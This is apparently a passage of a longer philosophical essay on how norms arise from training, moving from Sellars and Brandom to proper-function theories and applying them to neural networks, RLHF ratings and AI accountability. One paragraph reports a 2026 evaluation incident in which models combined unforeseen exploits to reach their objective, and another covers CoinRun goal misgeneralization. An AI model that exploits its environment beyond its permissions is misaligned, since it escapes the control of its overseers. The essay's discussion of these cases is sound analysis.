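In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars raised a problem for the idea that learning a language is learning to obey its rules. To obey a rule about how to use a word, a child would have to understand the rule, which is itself a sentence about words. She would therefore need to know another language before she could learn her first, a third before she could learn that one, and so on without end.

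Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, takes Sellars to be asking how norms can guide people who don't yet grasp them. It doesn't help to say that such a person conforms to the norms by accident, because the norms would then have nothing to do with what she says.

Sellars's answer was pattern-governed behaviour, which he explains again in *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974). Such behaviour fits a pattern because something reinforced the tendencies that fit it and extinguished the ones that didn't. The person or animal need not intend to produce the pattern. Natural selection shaped the signals of bees in this way, while parents select which tendencies to reinforce or extinguish in their children.

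Sellars distinguishes two kinds of "ought". An ought-to-do applies to what someone should do, while an ought-to-be concerns how things should be. For example, people ought to feel sorrow for the bereaved, although sorrow is not an action. Likewise, a child ought to respond to red things with "This is red". Her parents reason that because she ought to respond this way, they ought to do whatever will bring it about. She comes to conform to the ought-to-be because her parents act on this ought-to-do, which she doesn't know.

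The child is somewhere between conforming to a norm and following it. A sugar cube that dissolves in water only conforms, since it would dissolve whether or not anyone thought it should. The child says "This is red" partly because other people think she should, so the norm helps to explain her behaviour even though it isn't her reason. The promise network is in the same position as the child, since its teacher chose the training targets.

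According to Sellars, a language requires three kinds of patterns: speakers respond to what they perceive, move from some sentences to others, and act on sentences such as "I will now raise my hand". Patterns of avoidance matter most, such as never combining "It is raining" with "It is not raining". These patterns persist in adults. An adult who passes from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men" is normally just inferring. If she said the second sentence only after working out that the first entitled her to it, she would be reasoning about what she may say. Inferring never becomes obeying an ought-to-do, so the regress doesn't return when the learner grows up.

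The learner comes to talk about talk. She can criticise what other people say, then what she says herself, and eventually she can propose new standards. Sellars thinks these abilities develop together rather than each building on the last. She has plenty of correction to learn from. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) cites a finding by Golinkoff that about half of the attempts at communication by children aged 12 to 18 months led to some kind of repair. It also cites a comparison of several languages in which people tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes.

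But Sellars's trainers already have thoughts about what ought to be, so it seems someone must have trained them as well. The bee example shows that a pattern can arise without a trainer, but it doesn't explain how a trainer could arise without one, because no bee needs to think that another bee's signal is wrong.

### Neither explicit rules nor regularities

In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom, a former colleague of Sellars, used the regress as half of a larger argument against two simple accounts of what a norm is. *Constructing Commitment* (Kiesselbach 2012) sets out the argument in detail.

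Brandom calls the first account regulism. On this account, an action is correct when it accords with an explicit rule, such as "Keep your promises unless you are released." But people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. For example, they may have to judge whether a shrug counts as a release. A further rule might be that any clear sign of consent counts, but then someone has to decide whether the shrug was clear. If every correct application needed another rule, nobody could apply any rule correctly. Some correctness must therefore be implicit in what people do without consulting a rule. This regress would arise even for creatures born knowing all the rules, whereas Sellars's regress concerned how anyone could learn a language.

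The second account, regularism, says that an action is correct when it fits the regular pattern of behaviour. Suppose villagers have bowed at each of their last ninety-nine greetings, and the next man waves. His wave breaks the pattern of always bowing but fits the pattern of bowing ninety-nine times and then waving. As with plus and quus, the past behaviour fits both patterns, so a regularist can't tell a mistake from a mere difference in behaviour. Brandom calls this problem gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a particular result.

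### What a community punishes

The villagers laugh at the man or scold him, and probably don't treat the wave as part of a complicated pattern. So perhaps a norm is whatever a community enforces through sanctions, which reward or punish what someone does.

Lauer retells the philosopher John Haugeland's example of a community in which this happens without language or thought. Its members, called conformists, are early hominids born with tendencies to imitate one another and to use simple conditioning to encourage imitation and suppress unusual behaviour. Together, these tendencies make their behaviour more uniform. Once a uniformity exists, it helps to preserve itself, because the members discourage departures from it.

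A small group of networks can behave in roughly this way. Suppose three learners each have one output for a broken promise, and an output above 0.5 means "wrong". There is no teacher, so in each round every learner's target is the average of the other two outputs, and it moves its own output halfway toward that target. Two villages of three such learners differ only in their starting outputs.

| Rounds of correction | Strict village | Lenient village |
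|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| One | 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Two | 0.69, 0.69, 0.63 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38 |
| Limit | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

These learners settle on a common verdict that nobody chose for them, whereas the promise network could only acquire a standard that its teacher already had. However, each learner's error is only its distance from its neighbours, so when they all agree, every error is zero, whatever they have agreed on. Neither village can therefore be wrong by its own measure, even though the strict one condemns broken promises and the lenient one excuses them.

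For some norms, such as Lauer's examples of greetings and folk dancing, only the participants' agreement determines what is right. Agreement does not determine whether claims about the world are right, since everyone can agree on such a claim and still be mistaken. A village whose doctors all trained one another could be wrong about which lumps are cancerous. Lauer adds that nothing in Haugeland's account so far distinguishes people who use language from hens maintaining a pecking order.

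Sanctions can also go wrong in individual cases. A father who hears a crash may punish the daughter who was reading quietly instead of the son who broke the vase. If being punished made an action wrong, she would have done wrong by reading. The natural reply, which is Brandom's own view, is that only appropriate punishments count. On this view, what anyone may or must do depends on which attitudes it would be proper for people to take towards one another, so we could not work it out from a full list of the attitudes they actually take.

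A second round of sanctions doesn't avoid this difficulty. The girl's mother may rebuke the father, but we can also ask whether her rebuke was appropriate. The gerrymandering problem applies to sanctions as well. If the villagers have jeered at forty people who waved, their jeers fit both a norm against waving and a norm against waving that lapses next year.

### Norms all the way down

Lauer describes Brandom's positive account as having three layers. First, people have normative statuses, which are commitments to do certain things and entitlements to do others. Second, they have these statuses because of their attitudes, which are ways of treating one another as committed or entitled. Third, to treat someone as committed to an action is to be disposed to sanction her if she doesn't perform it. Brandom defines a sanction as a response that makes a performance more or less likely in future,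 so that the definition doesn't depend on a norm. He regards the third layer as possible but optional.

Brandom is most interested in internal sanctions, which change what someone is entitled to do. Suppose a man breaks his promise to repay a loan. His neighbours could beat him, which would be an external sanction. Or they could treat his word as no longer good security, so that nobody has to lend to him on the strength of it. Describing this second punishment requires saying what the neighbours may now refuse to do. A neighbour who insists that they must still accept his word has made a mistake, and the others may change her standing in response. A practice could consist entirely of internal sanctions, as many games do, and would then be what Brandom calls "norms all the way down".

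Brandom thinks even assertion has this structure. In his Dewey Lectures, *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he describes making a claim as committing oneself and so making oneself responsible. Other people can then ask what entitles the speaker to the claim.

Gideon Rosen objected that Brandom's account is circular. He compared it with being told that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correctly attributed to Vermeer, which is true but won't help anyone who wants to know what makes a painting a Vermeer. Critics therefore argue that Brandom must either describe people's attitudes without normative words, in which case the description will fit infinitely many norms, or use normative words and so assume what he set out to explain. Brandom answers that we are always inside the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and judge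 what is proper from within it.

Rosen's comparison is a little unfair. An account of internal sanctions does more than repeat itself, because it describes how breaking a promise, losing credit and wrongly refusing a loan depend on one another. But it doesn't explain why the neighbours have entitlements rather than just habits of lending to some people and refusing others. Someone who thinks norms are nothing more than training histories would say that the neighbours have only the habits.

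Kiesselbach thinks he can close this gap. His main example is paper money. A dollar note is valuable because many people are disposed to exchange goods for it, which makes it sensible for each of them to value it. He says the circularity is in the economy, not in the explanation. Individuals can still be wrong, like someone who thinks a new Rolls-Royce is worth only $1,000. Nobody needs to punish them, since other people profit from such mistakes. Words work similarly. If a waiter brings tea to a customer who ordered water and insists that this is what "water" means, the customer can tell him what the word means in a restaurant. Her statement expresses her own usage and helps settle the usage between them.

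This is a good answer to the objection that any circle must be vicious. It explains how one person can be mistaken without anyone punishing her, but not how everyone could be mistaken. If all buyers and sellers exchange a note for two loaves, the note is worth two loaves. So the money example is a more elaborate version of the two villages example.

Kiesselbach's argument also depends on the claim that a theorist who says what a banknote is worth is expressing her own disposition to trade, and so takes part in the system she describes. This claim seems too strong. An anthropologist can correctly report how many yams a shell buys on an island without wanting any shells.

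Lauer, by contrast, thinks Brandom ends up dissolving the problem instead of solving it, by showing that we need two points of view and can't reduce either to the other. A participant sees what people ought to do, while an observer sees only what they do. On this reading, a complete record of everyone's training could include every relevant cause and still leave out norms, because it is written from the observer's point of view.

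### A natural history of correction

Jaroslav Peregrin, a philosopher at the University of Hradec Králové, wants to keep Brandom's account of rules but make it continuous with science. *Inferentialism naturalized*, his plan for a research project that ran from 2020 to 2024, starts from normative attitudes, which are people's tendencies to classify things as right or wrong. Speakers correct arguments they find inconclusive, reject inferences that seem inappropriate, and may eventually dismiss as incompetent anyone who won't do the same. Psychologists can study these tendencies like any other behaviour, and many rules depend on them.

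Peregrin draws on Sellars's distinction between what ought to be and what someone ought to do. Competent speakers think a pattern ought to be, so they press beginners to conform to it. The beginners come to see it the same way and press the next generation. Peregrin adds Haugeland's idea that censure makes people behave more alike. He also expects to find intermediate stages, from emotional reactions to an understanding of standards that apply to everyone, including oneself.

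Peregrin's hypothesis suggests where the first trainers came from. He thinks humans evolved a tendency to take normative attitudes, which made them rule-followers, and that following rules made them exceptionally social. A mutation that only made its bearer cooperate would have reduced the bearer's fitness and soon disappeared, so something else must have sustained cooperation. Biologists have proposed the punishment of cheats, the exclusion of people who don't cooperate, and selection between groups. In his view, all of these contributed, along with a tendency to experience social pressure as showing what ought to be the case.

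The first trainers would then not have needed to reason as Sellars's parents do. An animal that became irritated when others behaved unusually could have shaped their behaviour without any idea of what ought to be. The difficult step is from being irritated by an action to thinking it is wrong, which Peregrin's stages include but do not yet explain.

His approach has one clear advantage over Brandom's. A scientist who doesn't think waving is wrong can still report that villagers do, and so explain their behaviour without using any norms of her own. But like Turner's explanations, hers would not settle whether the villagers' attitudes were correct.

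### Ratings and accountability

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers or say which of two they prefer, and training adjusts the weights to make preferred answers more likely. Usually a second network learns to predict the ratings, so people don't have to rate every answer.

Suppose a model is asked whether it is wrong to break a promise after being released from it. Its two possible answers, "wrong" and "not wrong", each have a score of 0 and so a probability of 50%. The model answers "wrong", and a rater gives that answer a rating of −1. A basic learning rule then lowers the score of "wrong" by the learning rate times (1 − the probability of "wrong"), and raises the score of "not wrong" by the learning rate times the probability of "not wrong". With a learning rate of 1, the scores become −0.5 and 0.5, and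 the probability of "wrong" falls to about 27%.

The rating is a sanction by Brandom's definition, because it makes the answer less likely in future. The rater also resembles one of Sellars's trainers, since she thinks the model ought to give certain answers and acts accordingly. The model's answers are therefore pattern-governed, and human norms help to explain them. But this doesn't show that the rater has held the model to account.

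A person who is held to account can reply. She may deny that she did it, offer an excuse, or question her critic's right to object, and a good reply should change the critic's mind. In the example, the model can't reply to the rating, and the probability falls to 27% even if the rater pressed the wrong key by mistake. The rating also doesn't change what the model is entitled to do, so it is more like the neighbours' beating than their refusal to accept a man's word. But a parent who frowns at a baby isn't holding the baby to account either, so ratings may still be useful as a beginning.

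Schlangen makes a related distinction between norm conformance, which developers train systems for, and norm participation. Participants treat norms as reasons that they can offer, request and challenge. If someone says an animal is a tiger, another person can object that it has no stripes, or ask why anyone should accept that way of classifying animals. In 1893, the United States Supreme Court ruled on a dispute over classification when it decided that tomatoes count as vegetables for tax purposes.

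Schlangen wrote in 2022 that current systems were capable only of conformance. Chatbots now routinely explain their answers and withdraw claims when a user objects, so their behaviour no longer separates them as clearly from participants. His other argument, which doesn't depend on how well systems converse, is that a system can't suffer the consequences of what it asserts, so the organisation that deploys it has to take responsibility.

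Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, develops that point into a general argument that conversations between people and language models are one-sided in three respects: only people enforce standards of correctness, only people bear responsibility, and an output has no standing until people take it up. Training on human feedback makes outputs more like those raters preferred, but he says it can't give the model the raters' reasons, because there is nowhere in the system for reasons to exist.

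One of Fenoglio's examples is a security incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During an evaluation, models combined exploits that nobody had foreseen to reach their objective. Some people saw this as agents escaping control. Fenoglio replies that people had set the objective and the permissions, and that human institutions contained the breach and answered for it.

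Better models would not change his conclusion, because he thinks accountability depends on someone's position and not on behaviour. Being accountable means belonging to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction you, and you bear the consequences of losing your entitlements. No test of a model's abilities could show that it belongs to such a practice.

The best case against Fenoglio starts from this criterion. If accountability depends on position, then what is inside a model doesn't determine whether it is accountable. He can't support his conclusion by saying that reasons have nowhere to reside in the model, because on the view he takes from Wittgenstein and Brandom, a person's standing doesn't come from something inside her head either.

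People can also grant positions, and they grant them to children early. Like Williams, Sellars says that we classify a small child's first sounds as words "only by courtesy and anticipation". An institution could extend a similar courtesy to a model. Suppose a hospital keeps a record of a diagnostic system's claims. After too many unsupported claims, the system loses its permission to order tests without review. It can contest the decision, a panel has to answer its arguments, and it can earn the permission back. Its objections to the doctors' claims also count. This would be an internal sanction in Brandom's sense, and the system wouldn't have to feel anything, just as companies already make contracts, pay fines and lose licences without feeling anything.

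Ashery and colleagues observed conventions emerging in groups of interacting language models. Fenoglio, discussing this work, says that these conventions have no standing as norms until people take them up. But Haugeland's hominids did not need outsiders to take up their norms. If their mutual censure was enough for simple norms, models that corrected one another in the same way would seem to have such norms too.

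Fenoglio allows that future institutions might give artificial systems a normative position, and denies only that a system could acquire one through its own abilities. He could say that the hospital's arrangement would be a pretence, because people designed it and could cancel it, and the hospital would still answer for any harm. That may well be true at first. But a legislature can also abolish a kind of company, and parents answer for much of what their children do. He could add that children grow into people who care about their standing and hold others to account, while the system would only have learned which outputs preserve its permissions. This is a serious reply, but it depends on what the system is like and can do, so he would have to give up the claim that only position matters.

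Fenoglio is right that a rating doesn't hold a model to account, because nothing the model could offer in its defence would change the rating. But this is due to how developers use ratings, and it doesn't show that nobody could ever hold a system trained this way to account.

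## Standards set by the learning process itself

Ratings and frowns come from people who already have a standard. But a heart that pumps too little blood would be failing to do what it is supposed to do even if nobody had ever heard of hearts. Some philosophers think that failures of this kind can explain, without relying on anyone's judgement, how a learner makes mistakes. If so, a whole community could be mistaken, which was hard to explain when the community's corrections set the standard.

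Their central notion is proper function, or what a trait or mechanism is for. On the most common account, a trait's function is roughly what natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it for doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the pineal gland, whose function is to secrete melatonin. A diseased gland that can't secrete any still has this function. If the standard were whatever the gland is disposed to do, the diseased gland would meet it.

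### The hoverfly's rule

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan used this notion to answer Kripke. She agrees with him that dispositions can't settle what a person means, and she thinks they leave out purpose. Someone who means to follow a rule has the purpose of following it, and makes a mistake when she fails to achieve it. Kripke's sceptic could reinterpret any purpose a person stated to herself, so the most basic purposes must be unstated, and Millikan thinks they are biological.

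Male hoverflies hover in one spot and dart after passing females. A male doesn't steer towards the female but turns away and accelerates in a straight line that will cross her path. The biologists Collett and Land worked out how far he turns:

turn = angle of the image on his retina − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, or a turn of 130°. The fly presumably doesn't calculate this, but he has a mechanism that makes him turn by this amount. Hoverflies have the mechanism because such turns helped their ancestors catch females. Millikan concludes that conforming to the rule is one of the fly's biological purposes. It is his purpose even if he is blind and has no disposition to conform. If a gust of wind blows him to the right angle, he conforms only by accident.

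A sceptic can again suggest a different rule. Suppose no female ever produced an image moving clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. Every successful chase then also fits the "quoverfly" rule, which matches the original rule except that the male does nothing at those speeds. Millikan replies that the exception plays no part in explaining why the ancestors succeeded. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm because of its lining, not its colour.

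She then makes the case harder by supposing that all hoverflies have a blind spot for these speeds. Now the quoverfly rule fits both their dispositions and their past successes. Yet a male who stays still because of his blind spot is failing to do what he is supposed to do, since staying still at those speeds never helped any ancestor reproduce. A whole species can fail in this way at once, whereas the villages that settled on a common verdict could not be wrong by their own standard.

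Millikan admits that her reply assumes some properties are more natural than others. Without that assumption, the exception might just take longer to state in our language and not be a real complication. Lewis made the same assumption about addition, and Boghossian objected to it. The assumption is easier to accept for flies, because speeds and angles figure in the laws of motion and nothing about catching a female changes between 500° and 510°.

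### Purposes that an animal learns

Nobody inherits the purpose of adding, so Millikan also needs purposes that come from learning. In her example, a rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will avoid anything that tastes the same, but not the nesting material it carried home or the places it explored before the illness. Rats have an inborn mechanism for conforming to the rule "if you fall ill after eating something, don't eat anything with that taste again". When a particular rat eats soap and falls ill, conforming to this rule means avoiding the taste of soap, so avoiding soap becomes one of that rat's biological purposes, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before.

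The new purpose may not benefit the rat. Perhaps soap is harmless and an infection made the rat ill. Eating soap again would still break the rat's rule, even though avoiding soap doesn't protect it from poison, which is what the inborn mechanism is for. If the rat learned to avoid corn instead and has no other food, conforming to the rule will starve it. Millikan therefore distinguishes a proximal rule, about how to respond to a taste or a moving image, from a distal rule, about the result that response normally produces. A male hoverfly that turns perfectly to chase a pebble conforms to his proximal rule but not to his distal one.

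She thinks human learning works on the same principle. In her view, evolution gave people general ways of forming concepts, and these, together with ordinary arithmetic lessons, determine what a pupil means by "plus". She leaves the details to psychologists, but her whole answer depends on them. We can check that the rat is supposed to avoid soap because we can state the rule from which this follows, but nobody has stated the rules that are supposed to make a pupil mean addition.

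Millikan considers how we know that we don't all mean quus by "plus". She answers that if we did, "plus" would mean quus, and we would still express this by saying that we all mean plus. This is true, but it only shows that we can't misdescribe our meaning in this way. Kripke's sceptic wanted to know what determines that meaning.

### What an inner state indicates

Fred Dretske, then a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, started from information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he says that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain. The probability that it is so must be 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading guarantees that there is some. It follows that information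 cannot be false.

Since beliefs can be false, they can't simply be states that carry information. Dretske's solution was that learning gives an inner structure the role of carrying certain information, and that a belief is false when the structure fails to perform this role. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984), he adds that what the structure represents must matter to what it does. A picture of a black horse can cover a hole in a wall, but a picture of a white cow would cover it just as well. By contrast, a wolf that singles out a sick caribou must have some inner state that controls the chase because of what it indicates about the caribou.

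Fred Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* argues that learning can give an internal state the function of indicating something. Suppose some state of an animal indicates that a berry is bitter, and because it does, learning connects this state to spitting the berry out. Indicating bitterness then becomes the state's function, so the state misrepresents a berry if it occurs when the berry is sweet. Nobody has to assign the state this function, whereas a designer assigns the metal strip in a thermostat the function of indicating temperature.

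Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory. Millikan's hoverflies show one way a state can have a function without a reliable correlation. Males chase females, but pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges also set off the chase, because selection favoured speed over accuracy. The state that triggers the chase is therefore a poor sign of a female. Learning could likewise preserve a state that is usually wrong, if its occasional successes were valuable enough. Such a state would have a function without ever having carried the information Dretske requires.

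### What a weight is for

A network's weights may have functions too. The promise network has a negative weight on "release" because that weight brought the output for a released breach closer to its target. If someone erases the weight, the network will malfunction by outputting 1 for a released breach. The blank network, before any training, gave the correct output for this case, but only by accident, like the hoverfly turned by the wind, because no training had contributed to its answer.

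The history of network D, which answers 5 to 68 + 57, suggests a second standard, besides its teacher's, by which that answer is wrong. The weights on the two numbers are 1 because each step towards 1 reduced the error. The weight of −120 on the third input can't be explained this way, because no lesson ever affected it. The two weights with a function contribute 125 to the answer, and the weight without one subtracts 120. On Millikan's reasoning, D resembles a hoverfly with a blind spot. This is an advance on dispositionalism, which had to treat all three weights alike, but it still assumes that the lessons reduced the distance to the sum and not to the quum.

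It is debatable whether training counts as selection. In evolution, some variants leave more copies than others, but the delta rule adjusts a single set of weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson has argued that selection doesn't require copying, and that retaining some things and not others can be enough. Connections between neurons could then get functions from the way the brain retains them.

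A thing can also be there because of an effect that is not its function. If a man grips a live electric pole, the current running through him can stop him from letting go. He keeps gripping the pole because his grip lets the current through, but that is not the function of his grip. The philosopher Larry Wright's earlier definition of function implied that it was. He now requires the effect to be a "virtue", which for living things means that it is adaptive. For a network, the obvious candidate is a reduction in error, but this is a virtue only if the training targets are worth matching.

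In the promise network, a teacher supplied the targets, so the learning process only passes on her standard. The rat is a better example of a standard that needs no judge, because it learned from illness rather than from anyone's opinion about soap.

### When learning ends

An early version of Dretske's account relied on a learning period. Suppose adults make sure that a girl learning the word "dog" applies it only to dogs. Months later, she sees a fox at dusk and says "dog". Dretske wanted to say that her belief is false, because the lessons had given her inner state the role of carrying information about dogs.

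Jerry Fodor objected in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that there is no principled way to say when the lessons end. If they ended last week, the girl has made an error in calling the fox a dog, but if they are still going on, the fox is one more example, and her state is coming to carry the information that something is a dog or a fox at dusk. Fodor added that the adults' care makes less difference than it seems, because if a fox had come by during the lessons, the girl would have called it a dog then too.

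Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that a dog is present only if it guarantees that one is. If the girl's state guaranteed a dog during the lessons, it is hard to see how a fox could produce it afterwards, since the laws of nature didn't change when the lessons stopped. If it gave no guarantee, it never carried that information. Dretske could say that the guarantee held only in good light, but he would then have to say which conditions count, much as dispositionalists had to say which situations are normal.

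Learning in an artificial network clearly ends when an engineer switches off the updates. But she may switch them off only because her budget has run out, and it would be strange if a lack of money made an output count as an error.

A better reply, which does not depend on a learning period, is that the girl's tendency to say "dog" gets its function from the occasions that explain why she still has it. When she calls a fox a dog and her father corrects her, the correction weakens the tendency. The tendency survives because of the times she says "dog" when she sees a dog, so calling a fox a dog can be an error even during the lessons. Saying "broked" can be an error during training for the same reason, since a history that included the reason for each weight change, and not just the changes, would show that training was eliminating it. A tendency need not acquire its function at an exact moment,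 just as there was no first word that Wittgenstein's pupil read.

Functions can also change. Selection once favoured penguins' forelimbs for flying, but that is no longer their function. Some theorists therefore hold that recent selection determines a trait's function. Applied to learning, this view implies that one correction will not change what a connection is for, but a long series may. If all the adults began to approve of "dog" for foxes, the girl's word would eventually apply to foxes.

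This seems right for a word but is more troubling for a moral norm. Suppose an engineer retrains the promise network with the targets reversed. The theory at first counts it as a malfunction when the network excuses a breach that has no valid excuse, but after enough training it counts condemning such a breach as the malfunction. The theory never counts the change itself as a mistake, so a learner's history does not protect it against bad training that lasts long enough.

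### The coin and the end of the level

Another objection concerns properties that always occur together. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are flies. Selection might have favoured this behaviour for catching flies or for catching small, dark, moving things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the objection to Fodor in 1990, and PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes it as the main objection to explaining mental content by functions. Similarly, every breach in the lessons given to networks A and B came with a complaint.

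In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues describe an experiment that raises this problem for artificial learners. They trained networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the networks for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they then moved the coin, the networks still dealt with the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Networks did this much less often if the coin had been somewhere else in even a small percentage of their training levels.

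The agents failed to do what their designers wanted, but it is less clear that they failed by a standard set by their own training.

Millikan's account suggests that the rewards made getting the coin the standard. The coin and the end of the level always occurred together, but only the coin produced a reward. Running right became a habit because it led to coins, just as the hoverfly's turn became established because it led to females. An agent that runs past a coin therefore resembles a male hoverfly that makes a perfect turn towards a pebble. The objection is too strong as it stands, because selection can distinguish between two properties that always occur together if only one of them causes the benefit.

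However, this separates the possible causes of the reward but not the things an agent might have learned to detect. As long as the coin was always at the far right, an agent that looked for the coin had no clear advantage over one that looked for the end of the level. On Dretske's account, a state's function is to indicate what it indicated when learning recruited it, and in the training levels a state that indicated the way to the coin also indicated the way to the far right.

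Dretske has a method for separating properties that coincide, but it works only if the coincidence is an accident. If all the spheres in some area happen to be plastic, a neural state can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. In CoinRun, the program that generated the training levels always put the coin at the far right, so within those levels the connection was as reliable as a law.

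The agents' running therefore failed to achieve its purpose, but the agents may not have falsely represented where the coin was. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Tu Trinh and colleagues, 2024) supports this reading with tests of CoinRun agents that could ask for help. Agents whose requests were based on their internal state asked only after they had already made mistakes, and further tests suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all.

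Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, reported that an agent with a different design did go for the moved coin, without any new information about rewards. Its success must have come from how it learned or from what it observed in the new levels. This is to be expected if the original rewards did not settle what the agent should look for.

Causes are harder to separate when a person supplies the targets. In the lessons for networks A and B, the teacher chose the target of 1, and whether the breach or the complaint led her to choose it depends on her reasons. The history may still settle what the networks were supposed to respond to, but only because it includes what she was thinking. So in this case the standard does depend on someone's judgement.

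### A standard the learner keeps

An agent that runs past the coin cannot detect that anything has gone wrong. The reward changed its weights during training, but the weights are now fixed, and the score would not change them even if the game still kept one. The promise network's error signal also stops when training ends. If these networks have standards, they have them only because of their past training, and they can't use them to correct themselves.

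The philosopher Jonathan Birch draws on a study of mountain biking by Wayne Christensen and colleagues to explain how skilled toolmakers work. Kath Bicknell, an expert rider, remembers from a practice run that there is a small rock around the next corner, and she adjusts her brakes well before it. She has no time to deliberate, but a fixed routine would not be enough on an unfamiliar course. Christensen and colleagues suggest that she uses a mental model of how her actions affect the ride, which she adapts to the bike and the course. Birch thinks someone who makes stone tools needs a similar model, because each stone has its own shape and the toolmaker must anticipate the problems it will cause.

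Birch adds that a mismatch between the model and the performance feels wrong. In Wittgenstein's lectures on aesthetics, an architect looks at a door and says, "Too low! Make it higher!" Toolmakers seldom say anything, but they feel a similar discontent with a particular feature of the stone and know what to do about it. Each strike may feel right even though the emerging shape feels wrong. More skilled toolmakers are bothered by smaller errors. In Birch's view, the whole pattern of mismatches that would produce this feeling represents a norm, even if the toolmaker can't put it into words.

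Birch offers this as a hypothesis and suggests ways to test it. Neuroscientists have found that making Acheulean hand axes, which are ancient symmetrical stone tools, engages brain mechanisms of cognitive control. This is stronger evidence that toolmakers use a model than that the model contains a norm. Birch also thinks, more speculatively, that the human capacity to represent norms first evolved for learning and teaching such skills.

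If he is right about skill, a toolmaker's discontent makes her change her next strike. Her standard then affects what she does, which Ginsborg denied of the sense of fit. The toolmaker therefore comes closer than the promise network to doing what a norm requires because the norm requires it.

Birch's model predicts what a toolmaker will see and feel if her strike succeeds. Comparing the strike with what she expects to happen would not be enough, because she may be tired and correctly expect to strike badly, and the bad strike will still feel wrong. But the model must then already include a standard of success, which she presumably learned from teachers and from stones that broke in the wrong place. Engineers could give a network a similar standard and have it keep correcting its outputs after training. The network could then detect some of its own mistakes, though on Birch's account it would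 also need something like discontent.

A learner can keep to the wrong standard. Smith, who never carries when he adds, might feel uneasy if he found he had written 38 for 19 + 19, because his method gives 28. The function of teaching addition could provide grounds for criticising him that his own feelings don't. If people go on teaching addition because it gives the right totals when they combine heaps of things, Smith's method fails to do what the lessons were for. A toolmaker's standard would fail in the same way if he had learned to be satisfied with hand axes that don't cut.

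### What a function requires of anyone

The British philosopher David Papineau accepts a theory of content much like Millikan's but denies that functions determine what anyone ought to do. In *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999), he says that human knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to hit people with them. Similarly, our beliefs may have evolved by natural selection to be true, but this alone doesn't mean we ought to have true beliefs.

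Papineau thinks any such "ought" comes from a moral or personal value. He imagines an elderly man who would be upset to learn his real chance of getting cancer and so avoids the evidence. If the man's optimistic belief is false, it fails to do what beliefs are for. But the man doesn't want the truth about this, and Papineau sees no obvious sense in which he is acting wrongly.

Even wanting something may not produce an unconditional "ought". Papineau had assumed that if someone wants her car to go fast, and it will do so only if she tunes it, then she ought to tune it. John Broome persuaded him that this doesn't follow. It is true only that she ought, if she wants the car to go fast, to tune it.

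Papineau thinks Millikan is wrong to find norms of judgement in biological functions. But Millikan's answer to Kripke may not need norms that tell anyone what to do. Network D can be wrong about 68 + 57 as long as there is an answer it is supposed to give, in the sense that a heart is supposed to pump blood. This provides a standard in Hattiangadi's sense without a prescription. It will not satisfy anyone who thinks that meaning addition gives a person a reason to answer 125, because a history of selection or learning provides no such reason.

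The difference between what a network is supposed to do and what anyone ought to do matters more for promises than for sums. Papineau can accept that the network retrained with reversed targets is supposed to excuse breaches that have no excuse, and still deny that anyone ought to excuse them. He doesn't explain how moral values are possible, which he considers a problem for every philosopher, not just those who try to explain the mind in natural terms.

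## Moral values as learned patterns

Papineau left open how moral values are possible. Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, thinks that a brain learns them much as it learns to recognise faces. In his view, a person's moral knowledge is the configuration of the connections between their neurons, which years of living among other people have adjusted, and they use this knowledge as a pianist uses a skill. Some critics reply that he neglects the role of language, others that people infer rules faster than a network adjusts its weights, and others that some of the rules are inborn.

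### Theft at lunchtime

A girl in a classroom sees Johnny take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael. She sees a theft and within a second is telling Johnny off. Churchland, in *Rules* (2015), uses a case like this to explain moral perception. The girl's brain assimilates the scene to a prototype, a standard kind of situation learned from experience, and she doesn't consult a rule about property. The prototype brings expectations, such as that the banana is Michael's and that there will be a row when he finds out.

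Churchland illustrates the mechanism with a simplified network that recognises emotions in faces. It has 4,096 input units, each connected to 80 hidden units, which makes 327,680 weights, and five output units for five emotions. Training adjusts the weights until happy faces, however different they look, all produce similar activity in the hidden units. If we treat each pattern of activity as a point in an 80-dimensional space, happy faces cluster in one region and angry faces in another, and the middle of each cluster is a prototype. Churchland conjectures that the brain has a similar space for social situations, with regions for lying, cheating, stealing and so on. By scaling up his network, he estimates that a brain could hold at most about 1.5 billion prototypes.

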